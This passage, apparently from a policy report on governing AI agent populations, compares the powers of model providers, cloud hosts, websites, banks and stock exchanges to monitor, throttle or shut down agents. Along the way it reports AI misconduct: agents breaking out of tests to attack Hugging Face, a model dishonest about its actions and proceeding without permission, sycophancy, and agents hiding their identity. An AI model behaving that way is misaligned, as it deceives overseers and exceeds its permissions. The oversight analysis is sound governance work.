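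- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much the model reasons by default, because long delays were making the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April, after users said they preferred better answers.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it at every turn instead, so agents carried on working while forgetting why they had chosen to do things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
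- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its answers short. Further tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

These faults were more like the problem a balancing authority would handle than the break-ins of 2026 were, because a single change reached the agents of many separate owners. The faults mainly harmed those owners, who got worse code and used up their allowances faster.

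In both cases, noticing the fault and deciding to act took longer than the repair. OpenAI reduced the sycophancy the same night it decided to act, but that was two days after it completed the release. Anthropic's first change stayed in place for almost five weeks. At first, user complaints were hard to tell apart from normal variation, and neither Anthropic's own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the faults.

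Anthropic's staggered changes made the problem harder to find, because each one affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. But releasing changes gradually also keeps a fault from reaching every agent at once, and Anthropic has promised more gradual releases. OpenAI offers dated versions of its models through its API, so agents from different deployers may be running different versions. That should make a population less likely to act in unison, but reversing one version would leave some agents unaffected.

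### Would a provider cut off its own customers?

Providers charge for use, so curtailing it costs them revenue. The provider may also have caused the fault, as in both of these reversals, so stopping the model would mean publicly admitting a mistake. These conflicts of interest don't rule providers out, since many of the grid's balancing authorities are utilities that sell power to the customers they may have to disconnect. But those utilities answer to a reliability coordinator, while a provider decides for itself when a problem is serious enough to require action.

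The evidence on how providers use this freedom is mixed. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, partly because users liked it. Anthropic had argued that it needed to retain data for 30 days to detect serious misuse, but relaxed the rule after many customers found it hard to accept. Anthropic was also under competitive pressure, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) had reported in August.

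OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It had planned the release for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest with users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Cancelling a release is costly, but it is easier than withdrawing a model that thousands of firms already depend on.

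In nearly all these cases, the people most exposed to the fault were the provider's own customers. They complain and can leave, which gives the provider a commercial reason to fix the problem. With the purchasing agents, each deployer is satisfied with what its agent did, and the second supplier, which is harmed, may not be a customer of any provider. A provider that throttled the agents would annoy its paying customers to protect a firm that doesn't pay it. The reversals of 2025 and 2026 give little reason to expect that it would.

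The best reply is that nobody else can act as quickly or knows the model as well. Providers do act faster, at least for chatbots, since no regulator could have changed GPT-4o's instructions on a Sunday night. The claim that they know the model best is only partly true. Anthropic traced a loss of quality to a single instruction by removing lines one at a time, which would have been much harder for an outsider. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests missed the faults, and users' reports helped to reveal them.

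There is a good case for having model providers cut off agents themselves, but a weaker case for leaving the decision entirely to them when the harm falls on outsiders. The electric grid already splits these roles, with utilities disconnecting their own customers when a balancing authority orders them to.

### What providers tell one another

Much of the information shared between providers in the summer of 2026 came through public reports. Anthropic began checking its tests only after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. An OpenAI team had observed an agent reaching the internet in May. If Anthropic had heard about it then, it might have started checking two months earlier.

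The accounts of the GPT-4o and Claude Code faults also appeared within days of the repairs. They are detailed enough for a competitor to learn from, but such reports come too late to help anyone during an event. Chan and colleagues include incident reporting among the shared systems they think agents will need, so that people and other agents can report harmful agents they encounter.

New privacy arrangements will limit what providers can pass on. When OpenAI's system flags a customer's traffic, the company will have only a category and a severity to share, unless the customer volunteers more. That would give another provider little evidence for recognising the same attacker.

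A surge of ordinary activity is easier to report, because totals would show much of it. If each of the four providers published a running count of calls that place orders, anyone could add the counts and see that 5,000 agents were buying at once, without reading any prompts. The providers would first have to agree on what to count and find a way to count calls from customers whose content they do not keep. Publishing the counts would also show each provider the others' sales in real time, which is a good reason to send the figures to a third party instead.

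## What can cloud and data-centre operators see and stop?

A compute host is a cloud company or data-centre operator whose machines run models or agents. Competing model providers may rent from the same host, so a host could in principle add up activity that each provider sees only in part. It can also switch machines off without the provider's consent. But hosts know far less than providers about what the machines are doing, and shutting machines off usually affects other customers too.

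### Three jobs that one company may combine

The furniture maker's purchasing agent depends on hosts in three ways:

- Hosting the model means running it on accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI. The host's customer is normally the model provider, so the furniture maker's name appears nowhere in its accounts.
- Hosting the agent software means running the harness, which needs only an ordinary server. The furniture maker might rent one from a different cloud company.
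- Running the building means supplying space, power, cooling and physical security. At a colocation site, several clients keep their own equipment in one building, and the operator may not own any of the computers.

Google does all three for its own models. When a cloud company also sells another firm's model directly, as Amazon does with Claude, it deals with deployers itself and may hold their retained data. In other cases, each host has only part of the information.

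Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, used interviews and companies' privacy policies to work out what hosts collect:

| Information | Do hosts have it? | Can customers disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, IP addresses | Yes | Often |
| Type of hardware and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power draw and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, but the work becomes less efficient |
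| How hard each chip is working | Some do | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Code and data | Normally no | They rarely need to |

Unlike the model provider, the company hosting the agent software can log which outside addresses its customers' servers contact, and when. If thousands of servers with separate owners suddenly connected to the second timber supplier, the host could notice, even if the agents used models from four different providers. It would not know whether they were placing orders or reading the price list. A supplier that shares its web address with other businesses would also be harder to pick out. The building operator might see only that one tenant was drawing 3 MW.

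Contracts, encryption and privacy law limit hosts' access to customers' content. Cloud companies generally promise not to look at customers' data except to keep the machines working or when the law compels them. Encryption hides the content of traffic from the companies that carry it, and some newer chips can hide code and data even from the company running the machine. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR restrict the use of personal data, which prompts often contain. These laws place fewer restrictions on information about companies, so a host could share chip hours more easily than prompts.

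### Why computing load is a poor signal

Grid operators can work from load because load is what they have to manage, whatever people use the electricity for. Computing load is a by-product of what agents do, and a model needs about as much computing to cancel an order as to confirm one.

Suppose the 5,000 purchasing agents spend the morning comparing prices, each making 40 model calls a minute. The confusing notice arrives, and they switch to cancelling and reordering at the same rate. Thirty seconds later the second supplier has 5,000 new orders, but the load on the chips has barely changed. If the agents had instead misread the notice as a reason to stop buying timber, load might have fallen while the suppliers lost orders. A large rise in load could just as easily come from thousands of firms closing their books at the end of the quarter.

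The attack on Hugging Face would also have been hard to spot this way, because the attacking agents' computing load probably looked like part of the test they were taking.

Hosts can often tell what kind of computing a customer is doing. Training a large model, for example, keeps many chips busy at a steady rate with little outside traffic, whereas a model in use constantly exchanges data with the internet. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on data from more than 3,000 workloads, that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. They warn that researchers mostly ran those workloads themselves, in tidier conditions than those in a commercial data centre. Even a 5% error rate would mean 500 mistakes a day for a host that checked 10,000 workloads daily. And a perfect classifier would still group the purchasing agents with a chatbot helping with homework, because both are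 models in use.

Load is more useful for estimating the size of an agent population. It rises with the number of copies of a model running and the speed at which they work, so hosts could give a rough total even for providers that publish nothing. Hosts could also tell from a sudden drop in load that a large service had stopped. But the total would include chatbots as well as agents, and it would be little help in judging whether anyone needed to intervene.

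### From one chip to a whole site

A host can disconnect anything from a single chip to an entire data centre, and broader cuts do more collateral damage (Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, *AI Kill Switches*, 2026). A host can also slow a customer down by giving it fewer chips. Suspending an account is routine, but Heim and colleagues found that hosts could not cut off one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Picking out the purchasing agents among that model's users would be harder still.

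A hypothetical model serves 10,000 purchasing agents from four sites. Cloud A handles 4,000 of them in Virginia and 2,000 in Ireland, and Cloud B handles 3,000 in Ohio and 1,000 in Singapore. At each site, these agents use 2% of the computing, other users of the same model use 38%, and unrelated customers use 60%.

| Cut | Purchasing agents it interrupts | Other computing lost for each unit of theirs |
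|---|---|---|
| Cloud A closes its Virginia site | 4,000 | 49 units |
| Cloud A suspends the model provider's account | 6,000 | 19 units |
| Both clouds suspend the provider's account | 10,000 | 19 units |
| The provider blocks the purchasing agents itself | 10,000 | Few or none, if it can identify them |

The first two rows are optimistic because they hold only if the work stays where it is. If the Virginia site closes, the provider will probably send that site's calls to the other three. If those sites have spare capacity, the 4,000 agents will pause briefly and then carry on ordering timber. A clinic whose booking system runs only in Virginia will stay offline. Nearly all the damage from closing the site could therefore fall on people who have nothing to do with the agents.

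Hosts could instead try to stop the harnesses, which are the agents' own software. But the 10,000 harnesses would be spread over thousands of accounts at many companies, and hosts would have trouble telling which servers ran them. The furniture maker might also keep its website and payroll on the same account as its agent, so suspending the account could shut those down too.

Utilities know which circuits serve hospitals, so they can keep hospitals supplied when they cut off other customers. To do the same, a cloud company would need a list of the critical services that depend on it, including those that depend on it through another software firm. Anyone with the power to close a whole site, which some UK proposals would give ministers, would need that list too.

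### Compute hosts as intermediaries for regulators

Heim and colleagues argue that governments should use compute hosts as intermediaries, much as they use banks to enforce laws against money laundering. Hosts would secure the models on their machines, keep records of customers, check what customers report about their computing, and restrict those who break the rules. Few companies have enough chips for the most advanced AI, so a regulator would deal with only a few hosts, and billing records are hard to falsify.

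The proposal works better for training large models than for agents. Training can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, so a host has time to compare a developer's report with the chip hours the developer used and ask questions. But the purchasing agents finish in 30 seconds, and their chip hours look normal.

Keeping records would still help after an incident. It took a week to establish whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. If hosts could match internet addresses to verified customers, investigators might have an answer within hours, unless the agents had connected through other people's machines. Hosts could also stop a model if its provider refused a lawful order to do so. In both roles, hosts would rely on others to recognise the problem, which seems right given how little hosts can see.

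A host may not be independent enough even for this. Some AI companies run their own data centres, and others have close financial ties to their hosts, as Anthropic does with Amazon. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and suggest outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection and possibly direct inspections. A host that owns part of a model provider would lose both hosting revenue and some of the value of its stake by cutting the provider off.

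### Know-your-customer rules

Know-your-customer rules require a company to verify its customers' identities. The US government has been trying to apply them to cloud providers since an executive order in January 2021. The Department of Commerce asked for comments that September, but no rule followed, according to Mayer Brown (2024). In October 2023, President Biden issued a broader order on AI, which added requirements to check the customers of foreign resellers and to report foreigners who train large models.

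In early 2024, the department proposed a rule that, according to Blank Rome, would have required US cloud companies to identify their customers and report foreigners training large models that could assist cyberattacks. The rule would also have let the department restrict access for particular foreigners or for people in particular countries. Heim and colleagues noted that neither the existing powers nor the proposal explicitly let the government make a host stop a foreign customer from training a model merely because somebody might misuse it later. The powers also did not cover risks from models developed in the United States.

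President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. A March 2025 database copy of the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* still lists it as a proposal. The United States apparently had no general requirement of this kind by December 2026, when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was preparing to renew a call for one. According to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026), Smith wanted the government to require cloud companies to screen customers who develop AI and to report questionable behaviour. Microsoft sells cloud services itself and could absorb the cost of such checks more easily than a small competitor.

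Some checks have come through export law instead. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, began reviewing applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, rather than presuming it would refuse them. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applicants must describe how the company receiving the chips will screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and name any intended cloud users in certain countries.

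Identity checks would do little about the purchasing agents. The furniture maker is a real company with a real address, and it would pass.

### A licence for remote access to chips

In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS advised that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside US export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore go to a third country to rent chips that it could not import. A new rule narrowed that exemption on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring the controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

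Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's parent company is based there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that BIS uses to rate chips. The January rule covered chips rated below 21,000, so even the most powerful of those would reach the threshold only in groups of more than 570. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between sites.

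The rule shows that a government can regulate cloud access, including at data centres abroad. But it works through chip transactions and depends on where the customer is headquartered. If the owners of the 10,000 purchasing agents and the model provider were American, the agents would need no licence, whatever they did to the timber supplier. If the provider were Chinese and received a licence, the licence would give BIS no way to watch or slow its agents afterwards.

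The timetable is also far too slow for an emergency. Data centres that already provided significant computing to the companies concerned have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so the stated threat is to their supply of new chips. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that guidance from earlier in 2026 likewise did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had. A grid authority with equivalent powers could decide who may build a power station but could not order it to reduce its output at short notice.

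### Machines out of reach

Agents don't have to run in a large data centre. The furniture maker could run its harness on an office computer, where no cloud company could stop it. The agent would still need a model, but if that were an open-weight model on a local server, it wouldn't need a cloud company at all. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate data centres above 1 MW if they host several clients, and from 10 MW if they serve a single organisation. Gowling WLG notes that smaller server rooms would fall outside it. Even at large sites, the duties cover the operator's own networks and systems, so operators would not have to monitor what their customers' agents do.

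National borders also limit what hosts can stop. A multinational cloud company can suspend an account at all its sites, but the operator of a building in Ireland cannot stop a computer in Singapore, and neither can the Irish government. A US government order to an American cloud company may conflict with the law of the country where its machines are. If one country acts alone, customers can move their work elsewhere, and Heim and colleagues expect the riskiest projects to have the most reason to do so. They suggest creating an international body modelled on the one that coordinates rules against money laundering, or refusing advanced chips to countries that won't supervise their hosts. Refusing chips might persuade a government over several years, but chips already in the country would keep running.

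## What can websites, banks and payment firms refuse?

A platform is a website, bank, payment network or other service on which agents act. Platforms receive the action itself, whichever model produced it, and can often refuse it before it does harm. Even an agent that runs an open-weight model on a local server, out of reach of model providers and cloud companies, has to place its order on somebody's website. When 5,000 purchasing agents turn to the second timber supplier, four model providers each see a quarter of them, while the supplier receives all 5,000 orders and knows how much timber it has left.

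It doesn't know why the orders came, or that the first supplier has just lost 5,000 of them.

### From a slower queue to a cancelled login

The bluntest way to refuse agents is to block automated traffic, which requires telling programs from people. Websites often use puzzles called CAPTCHAs for this, but Chan and colleagues describe them as unreliable. They suggest also looking for visitors who work faster than people can. But an agent could get past that check by slowing down.

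A rate limit on each customer does not stop 5,000 agents from placing one order each. The supplier could instead cap the total number of orders it accepts per minute. With a cap of 100, the 5,000 orders would take 50 minutes to clear, but people ordering by hand would wait in the same queue.

Banks and card networks can hold a payment until the account holder confirms it, as banks already do when account activity looks suspicious. This catches some mistakes after the agent has acted but before money moves. It would help less with the timber orders, because the furniture maker would probably confirm a purchase that looked sensible.

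Finally, a platform can revoke an access token, which lets a program act on a customer's account without the password. When a model provider stops an agent, the agent's tokens can remain valid, and revoking them removes that remaining access. But revoking a token ends access to only one service. An agent that works inside its owner's browser may not have its own token, in which case the platform would have to log the owner out too.

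Whichever method the supplier uses, the agents it refuses will probably go elsewhere. If it stops after 1,000 orders, the other 4,000 agents may try a third supplier. If every supplier sets the same limit, the surge passes through five companies, and each has little reason to warn the next because they are competitors.

### Banks that keep agents out

In October 2026, US banks were restricting AI agents' access to customer accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that the banks had detected agents entering accounts, and even attempting transactions, in breach of bank policy. The banks were concerned about unauthorised transactions, security and liability for payments, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (2026).

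A bank can avoid disputes over liability by never letting AI agents into customers' accounts. A customer who gives an agent a password has let it into the account but hasn't necessarily approved every payment it makes. If the agent pays the wrong company, the customer, the agent's developer and the bank can each argue that someone else should bear the loss.

A bank could let an agent read a balance but not move money. Budgeting tools would keep working, but the agent could still leak what it reads. Blocking agents at login prevents such leaks but also stops the budgeting tools.

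Banning agents from bank accounts gives limited protection against an agent population. If the furniture maker's agent can't enter the company's bank account, it may still be able to pay with a card that the supplier has on file. The bank would then see an ordinary card purchase. A ban also gives developers a reason to make their agents look like human customers, so banks might know less about how many agents are active, making the whole population harder to monitor.

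### Amazon and Perplexity

A US lawsuit has tested whether a platform may refuse an agent that its customer has chosen. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person and of refusing to stop when asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

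Amazon's case against Perplexity relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, and a similar Californian law. Amazon had a helpful precedent from 2016, when the Ninth Circuit appeals court decided that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords with that company (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect and threw it out on 4 August.

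The appeal turned on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out how the assistant works:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the page, and the assistant carries them out in the browser.

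Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and the user is the one accessing the site, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. A court might rule differently on an agent that logs in from its developer's own servers. The court limited its ruling to the facts of this case and set no wider principles for AI agents, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*.

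Amazon again asked the appeals court to block Perplexity and lost on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). It then changed its approach and began blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta, on 20 September (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's conditions of use. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity in the district court, where the case continues. Both the block and the complaint rely on contract law.

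The appeals court lifted an order against Perplexity, but it did not require Amazon to let agents in. Amazon can still set terms for its site and enforce them by technical means. For now, a platform in Amazon's position can refuse a customer's agent if it can recognise the agent, but it can't rely on hacking law to make the developer stop.

Amazon's reasons for refusing agents are harder to judge. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Those are reasonable concerns for a shop, though Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords. But Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, and Perplexity has argued that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and show people advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

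One way to separate Amazon's motives is to see whether it admits an agent that identifies itself and handles passwords safely. Its public position suggests that this would not be enough, because it says agents must also respect a company's decision about whether to take part. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). A dominant shop with unlimited freedom to refuse agents could use safety as a pretext for excluding rivals, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the safety concern was real.

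### Fifty thousand ordinary requests

Even a platform with good motives and good detection sees only its own traffic. Suppose 50,000 agents, each with a different owner, want to buy one item each. Each agent asks the same 200 online shops whether they can deliver by Friday, then buys from one.

No agent sends more than one enquiry to any site, so limits on individual visitors don't take effect. Each site receives 50,000 extra requests. For a site that normally handles 2 million a day, that is a 2.5% rise, which looks like a slightly busy day. But if every site treats its 50,000 enquiries as likely sales, the 200 sites together will prepare for 10 million sales and make only 50,000.

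Adding up the sites' totals might reveal that something is happening. Suppose the standard deviation of each site's daily traffic, which measures how far it usually strays from its average, is 100,000 requests. The extra 50,000 requests at each site are only half of that. If busy days at different sites are unrelated, the standard deviation for all 200 together is 100,000 × √200, or about 1.4 million. The extra 10 million requests would be unmistakable, at about seven times that amount.

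Unfortunately, shops tend to be busy on the same days. With a correlation of just 0.1 between any two sites, the combined figure becomes 100,000 × √(200 × (1 + 199 × 0.1)), or about 6.5 million. The surge is then only about 1.5 standard deviations, and if traffic follows a normal distribution, a rise that large happens by chance about one day in 16. The sites would need to pool more than their totals:

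| What the sites pool | What they could learn | What they still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Total requests | All 200 sites may be having a busy day | Whether agents are the cause |
| Total requests from agents | Agents are unusually active | Whether 50,000 agents visited 200 sites each or 10 million visited one each |
| An identifier for each agent, with times | The same 50,000 agents visited every site | What they have in common |
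| Each agent's model and type of request as well | Whether most run on one model and ask the same question | What prompted them to ask |

Model providers may be able to fill the last gap, because they process the text the agents read. At 100 bytes a request, a full day's records from all 200 sites would take about 40 gigabytes, so the quantity of data is not a serious obstacle. The harder problems are getting competitors to share records within minutes, probably through some coordinating body, and giving each agent the same identifier at every site.

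### Identifiers, certificates and separate channels

Existing logins and internet addresses don't provide such an identifier. Chan and colleagues point out that an access token belongs to one service, so it can't link an agent's activity at two sites. Internet addresses can change, and several users may share one. The agent IDs that Chan and colleagues propose would work across sites and use cryptography to prevent forgery. An agent's ID could also link it to any agents it created to do parts of its work.

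They also propose certificates containing claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without human approval and how it handles sensitive data. A platform would need to check that a certificate is genuine and belongs to the agent presenting it, and somebody would need to be able to revoke it. Websites already use certificates to prove who owns a domain, but it is much harder to vouch for an agent's future behaviour.

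The certifier may also do a bad job. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often skipped the checks it claimed to make. One study found that the sites it had certified were less trustworthy than others. Even accurate certificates would do little about the 50,000 shoppers, because each of those agents could deserve one.

Separate channels for agents would help more with a surge. A platform could give agents their own interface, then slow or close it while people keep using the ordinary website. The second timber supplier could cap agents at 100 orders a minute without delaying anyone who orders by hand. Such a limit would be a small version of the trading halts that stock exchanges use.

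The separate channel would work only if agents chose to use it, however. Chan and colleagues suggest making it faster than the human website and giving it more generous limits. They warned in 2025 that these incentives might be needed soon, because agents would have less reason to switch once they could use ordinary web pages well. Comet already shops on Amazon's ordinary pages.

Incident reporting would cover some of what platforms miss, including agents on private computers where no provider or cloud company is watching. The system would have to filter out false reports, which an attacker could send in large numbers to distract investigators. Companies might also hide their mistakes to protect their reputations, so Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, as in aviation.

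Their last proposal for dealing with harm is to make more actions reversible. Banks can already void fraudulent payments, and US law lets people dispute fraudulent credit card charges. If the timber suppliers had a similar arrangement, they could cancel the 5,000 new orders and restore the old ones, but only until the first supplier sold the timber to somebody else. Merchants may also resist, since they can't plan around sales that could be cancelled. If reversal is easy, developers and owners have less reason to prevent mistakes, so Chan and colleagues suggest charging for reversals through insurance.

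Parts of this infrastructure exist, but they don't yet form a system that a platform can rely on. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, from 2024, gives agents a standard way to interact with other software. Google, with several large companies as partners, introduced its A2A protocol for communication between agents. Researchers have built software that can return an agent's work to an earlier saved state. Some civil society groups collect reports of AI incidents, but in 2025 no such scheme committed governments or companies to respond.

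Many AI agents seem to lack IDs. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and it made a similar complaint about Comet. If Amazon is right, prominent companies have been releasing shopping agents without an ID that shops can read. They have an obvious reason to omit one, because an ID makes an agent easier to block. Developers would probably adopt IDs more willingly if platforms promised to admit identified agents on fair terms.

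### Privacy

If an agent uses the same ID at 200 shops, anyone with the pooled records could learn what its owner buys, reads and worries about. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. Attackers could also use leaked records to find agents worth hijacking and plant malicious instructions on the websites those agents visit.

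Chan and colleagues reply that an agent can be linked to a person without publishing the person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it only for good reason, much as internet companies can identify a customer for a criminal investigation. A platform might learn only that some real person is responsible for the agent. They also accept that some uses of agents should not require identification.

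This hides names better than it prevents tracking. A long enough record of an unnamed agent's visits may identify its owner. A safer design would give the agent a different ID at each site and let only the intermediary match them. The 200 shops could then learn that the same 50,000 agents had visited all of them, without being able to track any one customer from shop to shop. But the intermediary would hold a record of everybody's agents, so a leak or abuse of power there could do more damage than one at any of the shops.

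## Do financial markets already have such an authority?

Financial markets are the closest working precedent for containing an agent population. Long before AI agents existed, trading firms were using programs to buy and sell without human approval of each order. These programs have many separate owners, as agents do, and exchanges can stop all of them within seconds. In the United States, the main halts apply on every stock exchange at once, so a refused order can't go to a competitor, as the purchasing agents' timber orders could. But brokers, exchanges and regulators each run part of the system, and none of them can see which AI model, if any, generated an order.

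### From one order to the whole market

Most investors reach an exchange through a broker, a licensed firm that is a member of the exchange. Since 2011, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, has required brokers to check every order automatically before sending it. Under SEC Rule 15c3-5, a broker must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself. If a customer wants to sell 1,000 shares but its program submits an order to sell 1,000,000, the broker's size limit should block the order.

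Since January 2018, European rules have also required a firm that trades by algorithm to have a stop function that can immediately cancel all its unfilled orders on every market it uses. The firm must know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU. The stop function doesn't reverse completed trades, just as a model provider can't recall an order that an agent has already placed.

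US exchanges protect individual shares with price bands, which ban trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the limit is 5% either way, so a share that has averaged $100 can't trade below $95. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, every US exchange stops trading the share for five minutes.

The last layer stops the whole US stock market when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. Suppose it closed at 5,000:

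| Fall | Index level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | All trading stops for 15 minutes, if it is before 3:25 pm |
| 13% | 4,350 | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same time limit |
| 20% | 4,000 | The market closes for the day |

The exchanges write these rules and the SEC approves them, much as FERC approves NERC's standards for the grid. The rules set the thresholds in advance, so nobody has to decide during a crash whether it is serious enough to halt trading. OpenAI's on-call staff had no such threshold in June 2026, when they let the ExploitGym tests continue.

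### Five seconds in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, share prices were already falling when an asset manager's program began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts at 2:32 pm. These futures contracts track the S&P 500, and the whole sale was worth about $4.1 billion. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reported that September that the program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

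This made its speed depend on other firms' programs. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program would sell about 900 in the next. High-speed trading firms were buying contracts and quickly reselling them to one another, which raised the volume without bringing in buyers who would hold them. If that tripled the volume to 30,000, the program would sell 2,700.

By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Fundamental sellers, who trade to change their long-term investments rather than to resell quickly, had sold a net 80,000, while fundamental buyers had bought only about 50,000. Other traders had to take the remaining 30,000, and many didn't want to keep them.

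At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange where E-Minis trade, paused trading in them for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. The asset manager's program kept selling until 2:51, while prices rose. CME's safeguard steadied the market without identifying or stopping the program, much as a grid operator can correct a surge without finding the chargers that caused it. The timing makes it likely that the pause helped, though one event can't prove that prices would have kept falling without it.

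CME Group (2010) played down the asset manager's part, noting that its 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was selling. This is a weak defence, because a program that aims for 9% of volume will always look small by that measure, and much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. The 35,000 contracts the manager sold before the pause were about 44% of fundamental sellers' net sales in that period.

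Individual shares had no common trading halt, and the crash got worse in that market. Many buyers withdrew. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules, but other exchanges kept trading them. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. A market-wide halt existed, but it required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9%. After 2:30 pm, even a 10% fall would not have triggered it.

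The SEC approved trading halts for individual shares within weeks of the May 2010 flash crash. From June 2010, exchanges had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. The current price bands began to replace that rule in 2013, when the lower market-wide thresholds also took effect.

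According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee thought that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. Other firms' programs can make new offers in five seconds, but a person could hardly read a headline. The right length for a pause in AI agents' activity would similarly depend on whether programs or people had to act during it.

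### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. On 1 August 2012, one of its own programs lost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's order of October 2013 against the company gives the sequence:

1. In late July, Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers.
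2. The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once switched this function on.
3. When the market opened at 9:30 am, customers' orders carrying the signal reached the eighth server. The old function kept sending orders to the market without registering that it had already filled the customers' orders.
4. Staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the other seven servers. That activated the old function on those servers too.

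The 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

The broker-level check should have stopped this, since Rule 15c3-5 had been in force for a year. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but hadn't connected the limit to the system sending the orders. The market's other layers did little. Knight's trades were spread over too many stocks to cause a market-wide crash, and the single-stock halts used at the time didn't operate in the first 15 minutes of trading. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, which left Knight with nearly all the losses.

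The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and some other market operators to test their systems and report failures. The regulation doesn't cover brokers like Knight. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the plan in 2025.

Outside investors had to rescue Knight within days, so brokers have a strong reason to make their checks work. But a model provider whose customers' agents flood a timber supplier with orders would not bear the supplier's losses.

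### What regulators can see

The SEC and the CFTC needed almost five months to publish their full account of the flash crash, partly because no single record covered all the exchanges. In 2012, the SEC therefore ordered the industry to build the consolidated audit trail, a database that follows each order in US shares and options from its origin to completion or cancellation.

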